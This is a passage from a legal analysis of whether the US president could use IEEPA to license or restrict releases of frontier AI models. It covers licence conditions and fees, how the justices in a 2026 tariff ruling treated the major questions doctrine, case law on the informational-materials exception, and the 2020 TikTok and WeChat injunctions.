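A licence is the strongest of the three possible bases for a test. The president would prohibit a class of releases and then license the models that passed. The statute allows the president to act through licences, and OFAC routinely attaches conditions to them. A developer that did not want to test could decline to apply, so the government would not be compelling it to do anything. Licences carried conditions as early as 1790, when, according to Thomas's dissent, the First Congress let George Washington set the rules for licensed traders with Native American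 nations. Washington's rules restricted the sale of spirits and required the traders to report to the government, or "give intelligence".

A developer would reply that the majority rejected a similar argument about tariffs. If the power to ban imports does not include the power to tax them, the power to ban a release does not automatically include the power to set any condition the president likes. But the majority objected to raising revenue, and a test of whether a model helps foreign hackers is much more about control than revenue. Courts would probably uphold the condition if it matched the declared threat. An emergency over foreign theft of weights, for example, would justify a security audit much more easily than a test of the model's knowledge of biology.

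The main weakness of a licence is that the president can require one only for what he or she could have banned. The provider in release B could avoid the test by dropping its foreign customers. Unless some other foreigner had an interest in the release, the president could then not prohibit it, and so could not require a licence for it.

### Charging for a licence

A government that licensed models might also want to charge for the licences. Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that IEEPA expressly mentions licences and that a licence fee can have the same effect as a tariff. The majority did not answer the footnote directly, but its reasoning suggests that a substantial fee would be unlawful. It distinguished Ford's oil fees because they rested on a statute that, unlike IEEPA, let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" and mentioned duties elsewhere.

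The law firm Arnold & Porter expects challenges of this kind, and its *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) suggests that challengers argue that fees and penalties under a general power to "regulate" intrude on Congress's power to tax. A licence that cost a developer a tenth of its foreign revenue would be easy to challenge this way. A small fee to cover the cost of processing applications is harder to classify. If the developer paid a private laboratory for the test, the Treasury would receive nothing, so the tariff ruling would hardly apply.

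Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence cites an 1857 case about Cahaba, Alabama, a town that had the power to license liquor sellers and charged $1,000 for a licence. The court held that so high a fee amounted to a ban, which the town had no express power to impose. The president's position under IEEPA is the reverse, since the statute expressly allows him to impose a ban but probably doesn't allow him to charge a fee.

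The constitutional bar on export taxes is a further obstacle for models that American companies send abroad, and Congress could not remove it by amending IEEPA. The bar covers "Articles exported from any State". Model weights might count as articles, but it is doubtful whether hosted access would.

### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political weight. The justices had earlier used it to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. In the tariff case, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett applied it. They stressed that the claimed power was new, that the government itself put the stakes in the trillions of dollars, and that the power to tax belongs to Congress.

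The same three justices refused to exempt emergency statutes or foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," Roberts wrote. But his reasoning on foreign affairs was narrower than that sentence. He emphasized that the Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, and left aside other powers that affect foreign relations.

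Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the major questions doctrine is for. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress. Once a court finds that an old statute gave the president a power, Congress can rarely take it back, because the president can veto the bill. He would apply the rule less strictly where the president has independent constitutional authority, such as command of the armed forces. Barrett sees the doctrine as part of ordinary reading. In her view, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the largest decisions itself, but context can show that it has delegated one, even without precise words. The difference could matter for AI because IEEPA mentions licences. Barrett might accept that as a sign that Congress foresaw a permit system, while Gorsuch might want words that more plainly covered a new technology.

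Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result on tariffs but considered the doctrine unnecessary. Kavanaugh strongly supports it in domestic cases but would not apply it to foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad discretion. The dissenters pointed out that the court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. By Kavanaugh's count, six of the nine justices would not apply it to foreign affairs, because three do not use it at all and the three dissenters would limit it to domestic cases.

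Only three justices joined the part of the opinion that refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, so lower courts do not have to follow it. That is a reason for caution about Arnold & Porter's early commentary, which calls the refusal a "holding" that challengers can use elsewhere. Challengers can still raise the doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions, as the firm suggests.

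### Which justices would object to a licensing regime for AI

Using IEEPA to require government permission for every frontier release in the United States, including releases to Americans only, would be new in the statute's history. The government's June 2026 review framework sets no precedent for this because it is voluntary. It is uncertain how the nine justices who decided the tariff case would vote, but their opinions give some indication.

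Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would have the most obvious objection under the major questions doctrine, because the power would be new, would govern a large industry, and would rest on general words from 1977. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could object without that doctrine. Kagan's opinion describes the listed powers as penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce, and a sale by an American company to an American customer is not foreign commerce.

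Thomas voted to uphold the tariffs because he considers importing a privilege, so Congress may hand control of it to the president. But in his view Congress cannot delegate, even in clear words, the power to make rules for private conduct at home if breaking them can cost people their liberty or property. That reasoning would count against domestic licensing under IEEPA, since breaking an IEEPA order can lead to 20 years in prison.

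Kavanaugh and Alito, who joined Kavanaugh's opinion without writing separately, are the hardest to predict. Kavanaugh treated tariffs as a foreign affairs matter partly because they do not apply to goods produced in America. That reason would not hold for an American model offered to Americans, so he might apply the doctrine in the ordinary way. His opinion sets out four considerations: whether the power is new, how past administrations have read the statute, whether the subject fits the official's expertise, and whether the words are obscure. The first two would favour the developer. On the other two, the government could answer that national security falls within the president's expertise and that the statute names licences.

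The reasoning of seven justices would therefore count against a purely domestic regime, and the other two justices' reasoning might too. But if the government licensed only transfers to foreigners, Kagan's group would see a restriction on foreign commerce, and the dissenters would defer to the president. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would be likely to raise the major questions doctrine, and their strongest reason for applying it, that the power to tax was at stake, would be missing.

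The developer could still argue that no president had used IEEPA this way before. That argument does not depend on the doctrine, since the six-justice majority also relied on the lack of past practice. But it is weaker against an emergency law, which Congress wrote for threats it could not foresee. Kavanaugh similarly wrote that IEEPA is not a "use-it-or-lose-it" power. A government that regulated only foreign transfers would have a good chance of winning, with the odd result that a company might have to test a model before selling access in Canada but could sell the same model untested in Ohio.

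## The exception for informational materials and its limits

An order that controls only foreign transfers has the best chance of falling within IEEPA's grant of power. But the informational-materials exception protects imports and exports, so the government would have to show that the material being transferred is not information, or that it falls within one of the limits that agencies and courts have placed on the exception.

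### What the words cover

Section 1702(b), in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, bars the president from using IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" four subjects: personal communications, humanitarian donations, information and travel. The president can override the protection for donations by determining that they would seriously impair his or her ability to deal with the emergency, but Congress provided no such override for information.

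The exception's opening words use only two of IEEPA's nine verbs, so the government could reasonably argue that the president may still investigate a shipment of books or demand records about it. But holding the books for a year during an investigation would keep them from readers just as a ban would, and the word "indirectly" should rule out such a delay.

"Indirectly" also covers at least some rules about payment. Under the old Cuban embargo, a company could import books and films for sale only if it put the payment into a blocked account, from which the Cuban seller could not withdraw money. In *United States v. Amirnazmi*, Judge Anthony Scirica (2011) quotes another court's view that this arrangement allowed the imports in name but "in reality banned" them.

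It is less certain how far the word "indirectly" extends beyond payment. In *Walsh v. Brady*, Judge Gerhard Gesell (1989) recounts that Daniel Walsh, an importer of political posters, wanted a licence to visit Cuba solely to arrange shipments, but limits on travel spending stood in his way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the limits, and so did the appeals court, which saw their main purpose as keeping hard currency out of Cuba. A rule can therefore make importing harder without counting as an indirect ban, at least if its main purpose is to regulate something else.

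The exception applies to imports "from any country" and exports "to any country", so it protects trade even with a country under a full embargo. It also applies "whether commercial or otherwise", so a bookseller has the same protection as a library. It covers "any information or informational materials", regardless of format or medium of transmission. The listed examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, but the phrase "including but not limited to" means that other items can qualify too. Congress did not define "information", and most of the later disputes come from that omission. A second sentence excludes some export-controlled items and acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

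### The separate exception for personal communications

IEEPA has protected personal communications since 1977 and informational materials since 1988. The personal-communications exception covers "any postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve a transfer of "anything of value". A letter to a cousin in Tehran would lose this protection if it contained a cheque.

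Advice is harder to classify. If useful information counted as a thing of value, much ordinary correspondence would lose its protection, including a letter explaining how to mend a pump. But a rule that information never counts would protect a $50,000 report that a consultant emailed to a client as a personal message. The statute doesn't include a test of whether people normally pay for what the sender supplied, though a court might apply one.

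This exception is narrower than the one for information because it has no words protecting commercial exchanges, but it is also broader because Congress did not exclude export-controlled material from it. TikTok relied on both exceptions to challenge the 2020 orders.

### Why Congress acted in 1988

Courts used to allow embargoes that kept out foreign books. In 1968 the federal appeals court in New York upheld a complete ban on importing publications from China, North Korea and North Vietnam. It reasoned that the ban was meant to limit the flow of dollars to hostile countries and that its effect on readers was incidental. By that reasoning, almost any embargo could include books. Customs officers seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries, and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for material from Cuba.

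In August 1988 Congress added the exception, often called the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, to both TWEA and IEEPA as part of a large trade act. Congress left little explanation of it. The conference report on an earlier version of the bill, which Ronald Reagan vetoed over an unrelated provision on factory closings, does little more than repeat the exception's wording. In *Cernuda v. Heavey*, Judge Kenneth Ryskamp (1989) found better evidence of Congress's intent in a 1987 report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee noted an American Bar Association principle that no import ban should apply to ideas and information whose circulation the First Amendment protects, and added that the principle applied "with equal force" to exports.

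The 1988 exception listed items such as publications, films and tapes, followed by "other informational materials". In February 1989, OFAC issued new rules that limited the phrase to information in tangible form and excluded telecommunications transmissions and unfinished works. Within eighteen months, two trial courts had reached opposite conclusions about OFAC's reading of the exception.

### Cuban paintings and a broadcast from Havana

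Ramon Cernuda helped run the Cuban Museum in Miami, which planned to auction work by artists who still lived in Cuba or had not renounced Fidel Castro. The plan divided the museum's directors and the city. Directors received death threats, and in May 1988 a bomb damaged the museum and a director's car. That December Cernuda asked OFAC for permission to exhibit the work of a Cuban dissident, but OFAC never replied. On 5 May 1989 customs agents searched Cernuda's home and office and seized about 200 paintings.

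The government argued that original art was aesthetic rather than informational. Ryskamp cited Picasso's *Guernica* in reply and pointed out that the museum's opponents clearly thought the paintings conveyed something. One buyer had set fire to a painting from a museum auction and announced that the motive was revulsion against "Marxist-Leninist propaganda".

Ryskamp accepted that OFAC's readings normally deserve great deference but found this one unreasonable. OFAC had explained in a letter that art was not a "publication", though nobody had claimed that it was. OFAC's own rules also let an American company import the master copy of a Cuban film and pay for the right to distribute it, and Ryskamp saw no important difference between that and buying a painting. He treated the statutory list as a set of examples and ordered the government to return the paintings.

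Cernuda had not imported the paintings himself. He had bought some from an American official and a Belgian diplomat who had brought them into the country. The government argued that it had to control such resales because a domestic market would encourage smuggling. Ryskamp answered that if the paintings were informational materials, the government could restrict neither their exhibition nor their sale. On this view, imported goods remain protected after they arrive.

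The decision covers only paintings, but Ryskamp wrote in a footnote that the 1988 amendment "totally exempts" imports of ideas and information that the First Amendment protects. A trial judge's footnote does not bind other courts, but this one is the broadest judicial reading of the exception from those early cases, and defendants have since based arguments on it.

Nine months later a New York judge interpreted the same words much more narrowly. The television network ABC had agreed to pay $8.7 million for exclusive live rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana. The seller would pass three quarters of the money to the Cuban organizer, so OFAC refused a licence. OFAC said ABC could instead pay into a blocked account, import videotapes it had not helped produce, or cover the games as news without paying for exclusive rights.

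In *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady*, Judge John Sprizzo (1990) ruled for OFAC. He thought "informational materials" was ambiguous because "materials" can mean physical objects or ideas and data. He therefore applied the Chevron doctrine, a 1984 rule under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He wrote that the amendment's history showed at best a general wish to promote the exchange of ideas, and that it did not address the difference between tangible and intangible information.

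ABC objected that OFAC's position was irrational, since Cuba would earn dollars from a finished videotape as well as from a live broadcast. Sprizzo asked only whether the government had a "facially legitimate" reason. He thought it did, because payments like ABC's could do more to help a hostile government than payments for tapes that already existed. He offered little support for that claim. Its best defence is that money paid in advance, unlike a royalty on an old tape, can finance an event that would otherwise not happen.

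### What the 1994 amendment changed

Congress rewrote the exception in the Free Trade in Ideas Act of 1994, moving the general term to the front of the list and turning the listed items into examples. The conference report said that the Treasury had interpreted the 1988 text "narrowly and restrictively" and that no embargo may restrict information that the First Amendment protects. But it also said that the amendment was "only intended to address some of those restrictive interpretations".

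| Narrow reading before 1994 | Where it came from | What Congress did in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Original art is not informational | The government's argument in *Cernuda*, which the court rejected | Added "artworks" |
| Intangible transmissions do not count | OFAC's 1989 rules, upheld in *Capital Cities* | Added "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and "news wire feeds" |
| Unfinished works do not count | OFAC's 1989 rules, upheld in *Capital Cities* | Nothing |
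| The government may restrict travel to arrange imports | OFAC's Cuba rules, upheld in *Walsh* | Added a travel exception to IEEPA, but not for restrictions already in force against countries under an IEEPA embargo |

*Capital Cities* is therefore out of date on intangible information. Its other holding, that the exception does not cover works not yet in being, survived the amendment, and the government has relied on it ever since.

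### OFAC's rule on unfinished and made-to-order works

OFAC's sanctions rules include the exception but do not extend it to materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", to the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing materials, or to marketing and business consulting services. The exception therefore does not cover an American who pays an Iranian author an advance for an unwritten book or co-produces an Iranian film. OFAC does allow prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though future issues do not yet exist when the subscriber pays.

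OFAC has struggled to define how much alteration the exception allows. In September 2003 it ruled that reordering an Iranian author's sentences or correcting the grammar before publication might enhance the work enough to be illegal. After meeting publishers, it decided in April 2004 that style and copy editing were exempt. In July it told newspapers they could also make an article more cohesive or argumentative to meet their editorial standards. That December it issued a general licence for ordinary publishing activities, so publishers no longer had to determine whether such editing was exempt.

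OFAC's rulings on databases are more consistent. In February 2003 it decided that access to a database of exempt information was also exempt if the search function did no more than "search and sort" the contents. The ruling did not extend to technical support or any additional product. Later that year OFAC distinguished supplying basic information from services that go beyond disseminating existing information.

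A respectable textual argument supports the rule. Congress protected the import and export of information, and commissioning a book is a different act from importing one. A person who writes a report to order is also selling labour, which sanctions normally cover. Without such a distinction, any consultant, architect or engineer could escape an embargo by delivering the work as a document.

But the date of creation is a poor way to draw that line. A made-to-order report may not exist when the parties sign the contract, but it is complete by the time it crosses the border, and the statute is about the crossing. "News wire feeds" are a more serious problem for OFAC, because a subscriber is buying stories about events that have not happened yet. Congress added those feeds to the list in the same act that supposedly left OFAC's rule alone. Excluding made-to-order work is easier to defend than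 excluding everything unfinished, and the most important appellate decision on the exception moved toward that narrower exclusion.

### Chemical-engineering software for Iran

Ali Amirnazmi was a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship. His company sold ChemPlan, a program that combined a database of chemical processes with a planning tool. The database contained public information and Amirnazmi's own analysis. Users could change inputs, such as prices, and the program would calculate the cost of a project under each scenario. Dow Chemical and other large manufacturers used it.

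Iran's state petrochemical company bought a subscription for $64,000 in 1997 and an update for $18,000 the next year. In 2008 the company signed a new licence for $270,000. Amirnazmi also signed agreements to supply technology for chemical plants in Iran, and he offered his help to President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad in person. A jury convicted him on ten counts, four under IEEPA, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

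On appeal, Amirnazmi argued that ChemPlan conveyed prices and scientific facts, so its sale was exempt, and that OFAC had no authority to remove unfinished works from an exception Congress had written to restrain it. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected both arguments. Judge Scirica applied Chevron and found OFAC's rule a permissible reading of the statute. He reasoned that Congress knew of the rule in 1994 and could have overridden it when it overrode the exclusion of intangible items. This reasoning is only moderately persuasive, since the conference report said Congress was dealing with some of OFAC's narrow readings and did not endorse the rest.

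Scirica then restated the rule in a more workable form. For commercial goods, he wrote, the key distinction is between materials that are "widely circulated in a standardized format" and "those that are bespoke". OFAC may not regulate the sale of mass-produced information, but it may regulate information made to one buyer's specifications. He thought this sensibly balanced the free exchange of information against the aim of denying material support to hostile governments.

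ChemPlan did not qualify for the exception because the evidence showed that it was tailored to customers. A computer technician who had worked for Amirnazmi's company testified that each package was adapted to the customer's industry. Amirnazmi had offered the Iranians several ways to adapt it to their needs and had advertised it as a dynamic tool. He argued that the rule was too vague to enforce because nobody could tell when a work was "fully created". The court answered that he could have asked OFAC. He had called its hotline, but he spoke of putting public documents on a website and never explained what ChemPlan could do. The government also had to prove that he broke the law wilfully, which reduced the risk of punishing an honest mistake.

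The decision leaves two questions open. The court assumed, without deciding, that software can count as informational material. It also did not consider a program that every customer receives in the same form but that calculates a different answer for each of them. The trial judge had treated customized reports as part of the evidence against ChemPlan, yet a spreadsheet program is complete when it is sold, even though its users have not yet made their calculations. The appeals court did not have to decide whether interactivity alone would have been enough. It asked only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted, and it had evidence that Amirnazmi's company tailored the program itself.

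### A cryptocurrency talk in North Korea

Virgil Griffith was an American researcher who lived in Singapore and worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In January 2019 he asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. It refused, but he went anyway and spoke to about 100 North Koreans in Pyongyang that April. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to North Korea without a licence.

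Griffith asked the court to dismiss the case. He said he had given a basic talk of facts that anyone could find with a Google search, and had received no fee. He argued that the talk was therefore not a "service", that the exception protected it in any event, and that OFAC could not lawfully limit the exception to existing materials. The government said that North Korean officials had approved the topics, which largely concerned money laundering and sanctions evasion, and that Griffith had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and taken questions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the speakers answered specific questions from people Griffith understood to work for the North Korean government.

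In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith*, Judge Kevin Castel (2021) refused to dismiss the charge. He held that unpaid work can count as a service, because otherwise people could help a sanctioned country for free. He quoted the test for the exception from *Amirnazmi* and found OFAC's rule permissible, although he deferred to it only "provisionally". He left a jury to decide whether the talk fell within the exception, because that depended on what Griffith had said and how far he had tailored it to his audience. At trial, the government would have had to prove that the planned services were more than "providing preexisting information".

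The conspiracy charge also hurt the defence. Prosecutors alleged a fifteen-month plan to help North Korea use Ethereum, which included the talk as one step and continued for seven months after the conference. Castel reasoned that even if the exception protected the talk, a jury could convict Griffith for agreeing to provide the rest of the help. He also rejected a First Amendment defence, partly because the exception already let people send existing information to North Korea.

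Griffith pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the talk was exempt. The court sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*). ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the term fell to 56 months in 2024. The case shows how much risk a speaker takes by relying on the exception, but it is weak authority on what the exception means.

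### The Justice Department's "expressive" limit

The newest limit comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule that restricts transactions that would give certain countries access to large collections of Americans' data. Without some limit on the exception, a data broker could call a million people's location histories "information" and sell them abroad despite the rule.

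The department dealt with this problem in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, which defines the term to cover only "expressive material" and exclude data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The department also kept OFAC's exclusions and added two examples. A dataset that a company assembles to a foreign buyer's specifications is not exempt, because it does not exist when the parties make the agreement. Linking several existing databases so that they describe the same individuals is not exempt either, because it substantially alters them.

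OFAC's older exclusions would produce the same result in both examples, so neither depends on the word "expressive". The new word matters for an existing dataset that the seller offers to every buyer in the same form. The bespoke test would treat that dataset much like a printed directory, but the Justice Department would exempt it only if the data were expressive.

The department can point out that most of the statute's examples, such as films, posters and artworks, are traditional forms of expression, and that the committee reports from 1987 and 1994 describe the exception in First Amendment terms. But Congress wrote "any information" and didn't use the word "expressive" anywhere in the statute. CD-ROMs and microfiche, which the statute also lists, have long stored directories, catalogues and tables of figures. The First Amendment history doesn't fully support the department's definition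 either, because the First Amendment can protect plain facts. Amirnazmi's lawyers cited a 1976 Supreme Court decision that protected the advertising of prescription drug prices.

The exclusion for export-controlled items is an even greater problem for the department. Those items are largely technical, and Congress would have had little reason to exclude them if technical data had never counted as information. The definition is also awkward for the government because it now argues that data can be too factual to be expressive, after arguing in *Cernuda* that paintings were too aesthetic to count as informational.

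### What an agency's reading is worth now

The government's main victories on the exception relied on the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it consistently. The ruling also left earlier decisions in place, including those that relied on *Chevron*.

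*Amirnazmi* therefore still binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Courts elsewhere can follow it but don't have to, and a judge might discount it because Scirica asked whether OFAC's reading was permissible, not whether it was the best one. *Capital Cities* and *Griffith* are trial court decisions and bind no other judge.

The government would reply that IEEPA's clause on definitions delegates the question to the president, and that under *Loper Bright* courts must respect a real delegation. But the U.S. Code allows those definitions only as necessary "for the exercise of the authorities granted by this chapter", and the exception describes authority that Congress did not grant. A president who could define "information" freely could shrink the exception to almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's decision to override OFAC in 1994. In a challenge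 to either agency's limits, a court would therefore probably consider the definitions clause but not treat it as decisive.

OFAC's "fully created" rule has much stronger legal support than the Justice Department's definition. OFAC adopted the rule within six months of the 1988 amendment and has kept it ever since, and an appeals court has upheld it. The Justice Department's "expressive" limit came more than thirty years after Congress settled the present wording. It also conflicts with OFAC's approach, because OFAC's Iran rules, as Scirica noted, allowed technology and software to qualify as informational materials. A court would probably uphold the exclusion of made-to-order work on its own reading of the statute. It would have more trouble upholding the "expressive" limit, since the statute doesn't use that word.

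### The tests that emerge

A court would first ask whether the item is information, which may depend on whether it accepts the broad reading of "any information" or the Justice Department's narrower one. It would then ask whether the item was complete when the parties made their deal, and whether the seller supplied it in a standard form or made it for a particular customer. If the seller also provided skilled help, the court would separate that service from the information. Finally, under *Walsh*, it might ask whether the government was restricting the information itself or something else, such as travel or a flow of money.

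These tests usually agree, but not always, as some ordinary transactions show.

| What an American sells or provides abroad | Complete when the deal is made? | Same for every customer? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed chemistry textbook | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| A year's subscription to a popular magazine | No | Yes | Exempt, because OFAC makes an allowance for it |
| A news wire feed | No | Usually | Exempt, because the statute names it |
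| A searchable archive of old articles | Yes | Yes, though each search gives different results | Exempt if the system only searches and sorts |
| An existing table of technical measurements | Yes | Yes | Exempt under the bespoke test, but not under the Justice Department's definition |
| A market study written for one company | No | No | Not exempt |
| A talk based on published facts, followed by questions | Partly | Partly | Depends on the evidence, as in *Griffith* |

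The magazine and the news feed are both exempt even though they fail a literal test of completeness, which favours Scirica's distinction between standard and bespoke materials over OFAC's original wording. The distinction works well when the seller either makes one product for everybody or writes something new for each customer. It gives much less guidance when a standard product generates different material for each user, and none of these cases required an answer to that question.

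## How courts stopped the 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

In autumn 2020, three federal judges suspended bans that the Trump administration had imposed on TikTok and WeChat under IEEPA. Two of the judges relied on the informational-materials exception. The bans applied to the services that kept the apps running, rather than to any video or message. An order against a hosted AI model might similarly forbid cloud companies to run it.

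### The orders and the banned transactions

President Trump signed both orders on 6 August 2020. Executive Order 13942 concerned TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, whose owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. Executive Order 13943 concerned WeChat, the Chinese company Tencent's app for messages, social media and payments, which had about 19 million regular users in the United States.

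Both orders relied on an emergency declared in May 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of communications technology, instead of declaring a new one. The 2019 declaration named no country, company or product. Three TikTok users later argued in court that the TikTok order went beyond that emergency and needed its own declaration, but the judge decided their case on another ground.

Both orders gave two main reasons. The first was that the apps collected large amounts of personal data that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain and use, in TikTok's case to track federal employees or blackmail people. The second was that the party might use the apps for censorship and disinformation, and this reason later helped TikTok in court.

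The orders left it to the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, to specify which dealings were illegal, and he issued a list for each app on 18 September.

| What American companies could no longer do | WeChat ban starts | TikTok ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the app or its updates in an app store | 20 September | 27 September, a week later than first planned |
| Host the app on their servers | 20 September | 12 November |
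| Deliver its content from servers near users | 20 September | 12 November |
| Contract to carry its internet traffic | 20 September | 12 November |
| Transfer money through the app | 20 September | Not on the list |
| Use the app's code or functions in other software | 20 September | 12 November |

The WeChat list, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions to Implement Executive Order 13943* (2020), applied only to dealings between businesses. It exempted messages and payments between users, so Americans could lawfully send messages through WeChat even though no American company could lawfully host the app. Ross said publicly that WeChat would be shut down in the United States "for all practical purposes".

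TikTok got more time because its owner, ByteDance, was negotiating a sale. A separate order of 14 August required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 12 November. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, was to supervise the sale.

### The WeChat users' free-speech case

The U.S. WeChat Users Alliance, a nonprofit, and several individual users sued in San Francisco in August, before Commerce had issued its list. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended all six bans nationwide in an order dated 19 September, a day before they were due to start.

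Beeler relied on the First Amendment. The users showed that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat, because China blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter and many users know little English. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity with more than 400 clients, most of them elderly or with limited English. Volunteers had taught the clients to use WeChat, and Peng said most could not move to another app.

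In the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states, a challenger can win a preliminary injunction by raising "serious questions" about a measure's legality, if the hardship it would suffer clearly outweighs the government's. Beeler found that the users met this test even if the bans were neutral about what people said. The government had shown that China's activities raised serious security concerns, but had offered little evidence that banning WeChat for every American would address them. The government could instead have barred the app from its own devices, as Australia had done.

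The users also argued that the bans exceeded the president's power under IEEPA, but they relied on the exception for personal communications. Beeler wrote in a single sentence that she could not conclude from the record and arguments that they were likely to win on that point. She did not rule on the informational-materials exception, so neither side in an AI case could cite her decision on that exception.

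### Three rulings on TikTok

TikTok and ByteDance sued on the day the lists came out. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), heard the case on 27 September and ruled that day, before the app-store ban was due to start at 11:59 p.m. He found that TikTok would probably succeed under both the informational-materials exception and the personal-communications exception. He suspended only the app-store ban, because the other bans would not start for more than six weeks.

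Three people who made money from TikTok videos brought a separate case in Pennsylvania. Douglas Marland, Cosette Rinab and Alec Chambers each had between 1.8 and 2.7 million followers, and Rinab earned $5,000 to $10,000 for each video she made for a brand. In September, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused to block the app-store ban, partly because the three had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm. The November bans, by contrast, would have cut them off from their followers. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Beetlestone suspended all the TikTok bans nationwide on 30 October, relying only on the informational-materials exception. A narrower order would not have worked because a hosting company cannot keep an app running only for three people and their followers.

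Nichols also suspended all the bans in a second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* ruling on 7 December. Beetlestone's injunction already protected TikTok, but the government had appealed, and a higher court could have lifted the injunction.

An AI company could offer evidence of harm similar to that in these cases. TikTok was adding 424,000 users a day when Trump signed the order, and Nichols accepted that users who left for a rival were unlikely to return. Beetlestone noted that the video makers could not recover their lost income from the government, because the Administrative Procedure Act, under which they sued, does not provide for damages. A developer whose customers moved to a competitor during a ban would have the same problem.

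### The government's defences

The government first replied that it had regulated only dealings between businesses, not users or their videos. Nichols answered that the exception also forbids indirect regulation and protects information "whether commercial or otherwise". He reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to mention commerce if a rule about business dealings could never count as regulating information. Beetlestone also rejected the government's argument, because the app would stop working for Americans without hosting and content delivery, regardless of how the list treated users.

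By November the government's lawyers were claiming that the bans did not indirectly regulate anything, even data. That was hard to reconcile with Commerce's stated reason for the bans, which was to keep Americans' data from China.

The government also warned that TikTok's reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", in which a foreign government could dominate the country's data services and the president could not intervene. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. A hostile state could also spread misinformation through a news wire, yet Congress had protected news wires by name. Beetlestone answered that Congress itself had created the zone when it passed the exception.

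The government also objected that the exception would make it impossible to freeze assets, which is one of IEEPA's main uses. Beetlestone replied that Congress had limited that power only where a freeze would regulate the import or export of information, and that some freezes might affect information too slightly to count. That answer is probably right for a bank or an oil company, but it is less reassuring for a foreign broadcaster or publisher, since freezing all its assets could silence it as thoroughly as a hosting ban. So the government's concern was more reasonable than the rulings suggest, although Congress is the body that could address it.

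The government's third defence was that the exception's exclusion for acts of espionage covered the data TikTok collected. Nichols called this reading "novel". The espionage provision deals with people who pass defence secrets to foreign powers, and can carry the death penalty. He did not find it plausible that it covered TikTok users' films, photographs or even personal details. On his reading, the exclusion might apply to an AI service that gave classified weapons data to a foreign government, but not to one that held information a foreign spy would like to have.

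The government also cited a 2014 law that lets the president use IEEPA against people who steal American trade secrets through cyberspace, and argued that Congress must therefore have meant IEEPA to cover internet companies. Both judges held that measures under the 2014 law are still subject to the exception. Nichols pointed out that the law expressly leaves other legal provisions unchanged.

Finally, the government relied on OFAC's rule that the exception does not cover works that are unfinished at the time of the transaction. It argued that most TikTok videos do not exist until a user opens the app and makes one. The judges gave three different answers:

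- In September, Nichols noted that people can film a video with their phone's camera and post it later, so that it is complete before it reaches TikTok.
- In October, Beetlestone declined to enter what she called a "technical and metaphysical debate" about when a video exists. She applied the Third Circuit's distinction in *Amirnazmi* between mass-produced and bespoke material, and put TikTok on the protected side because it distributed videos to a huge audience.
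- In December, Nichols rejected the government's reliance on the rule altogether. He said that it largely repeated the statute, and that it wrongly implied the president could regulate any marketing service, even as a way of controlling information.

Any of these answers was enough for TikTok, so the choice among them had little effect on the result. The choice matters more for AI, because a model's output almost never exists before the user asks for it.

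### Two readings of "indirectly"

The TikTok cases depended on the word "indirectly", because the lists did not directly forbid anyone to import or export a video. Both judges found that the bans regulated information indirectly, but they disagreed about what that means.

Beetlestone thought the bans fell within the informational-materials exception because they would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with some 600 million users abroad. The government had argued that only the bans' intended target mattered, and that the target was TikTok's commercial dealings. She thought Congress had rejected that argument in 1988, and she read the word "indirectly" in the exception as its response to the courts that had upheld embargoes on books.

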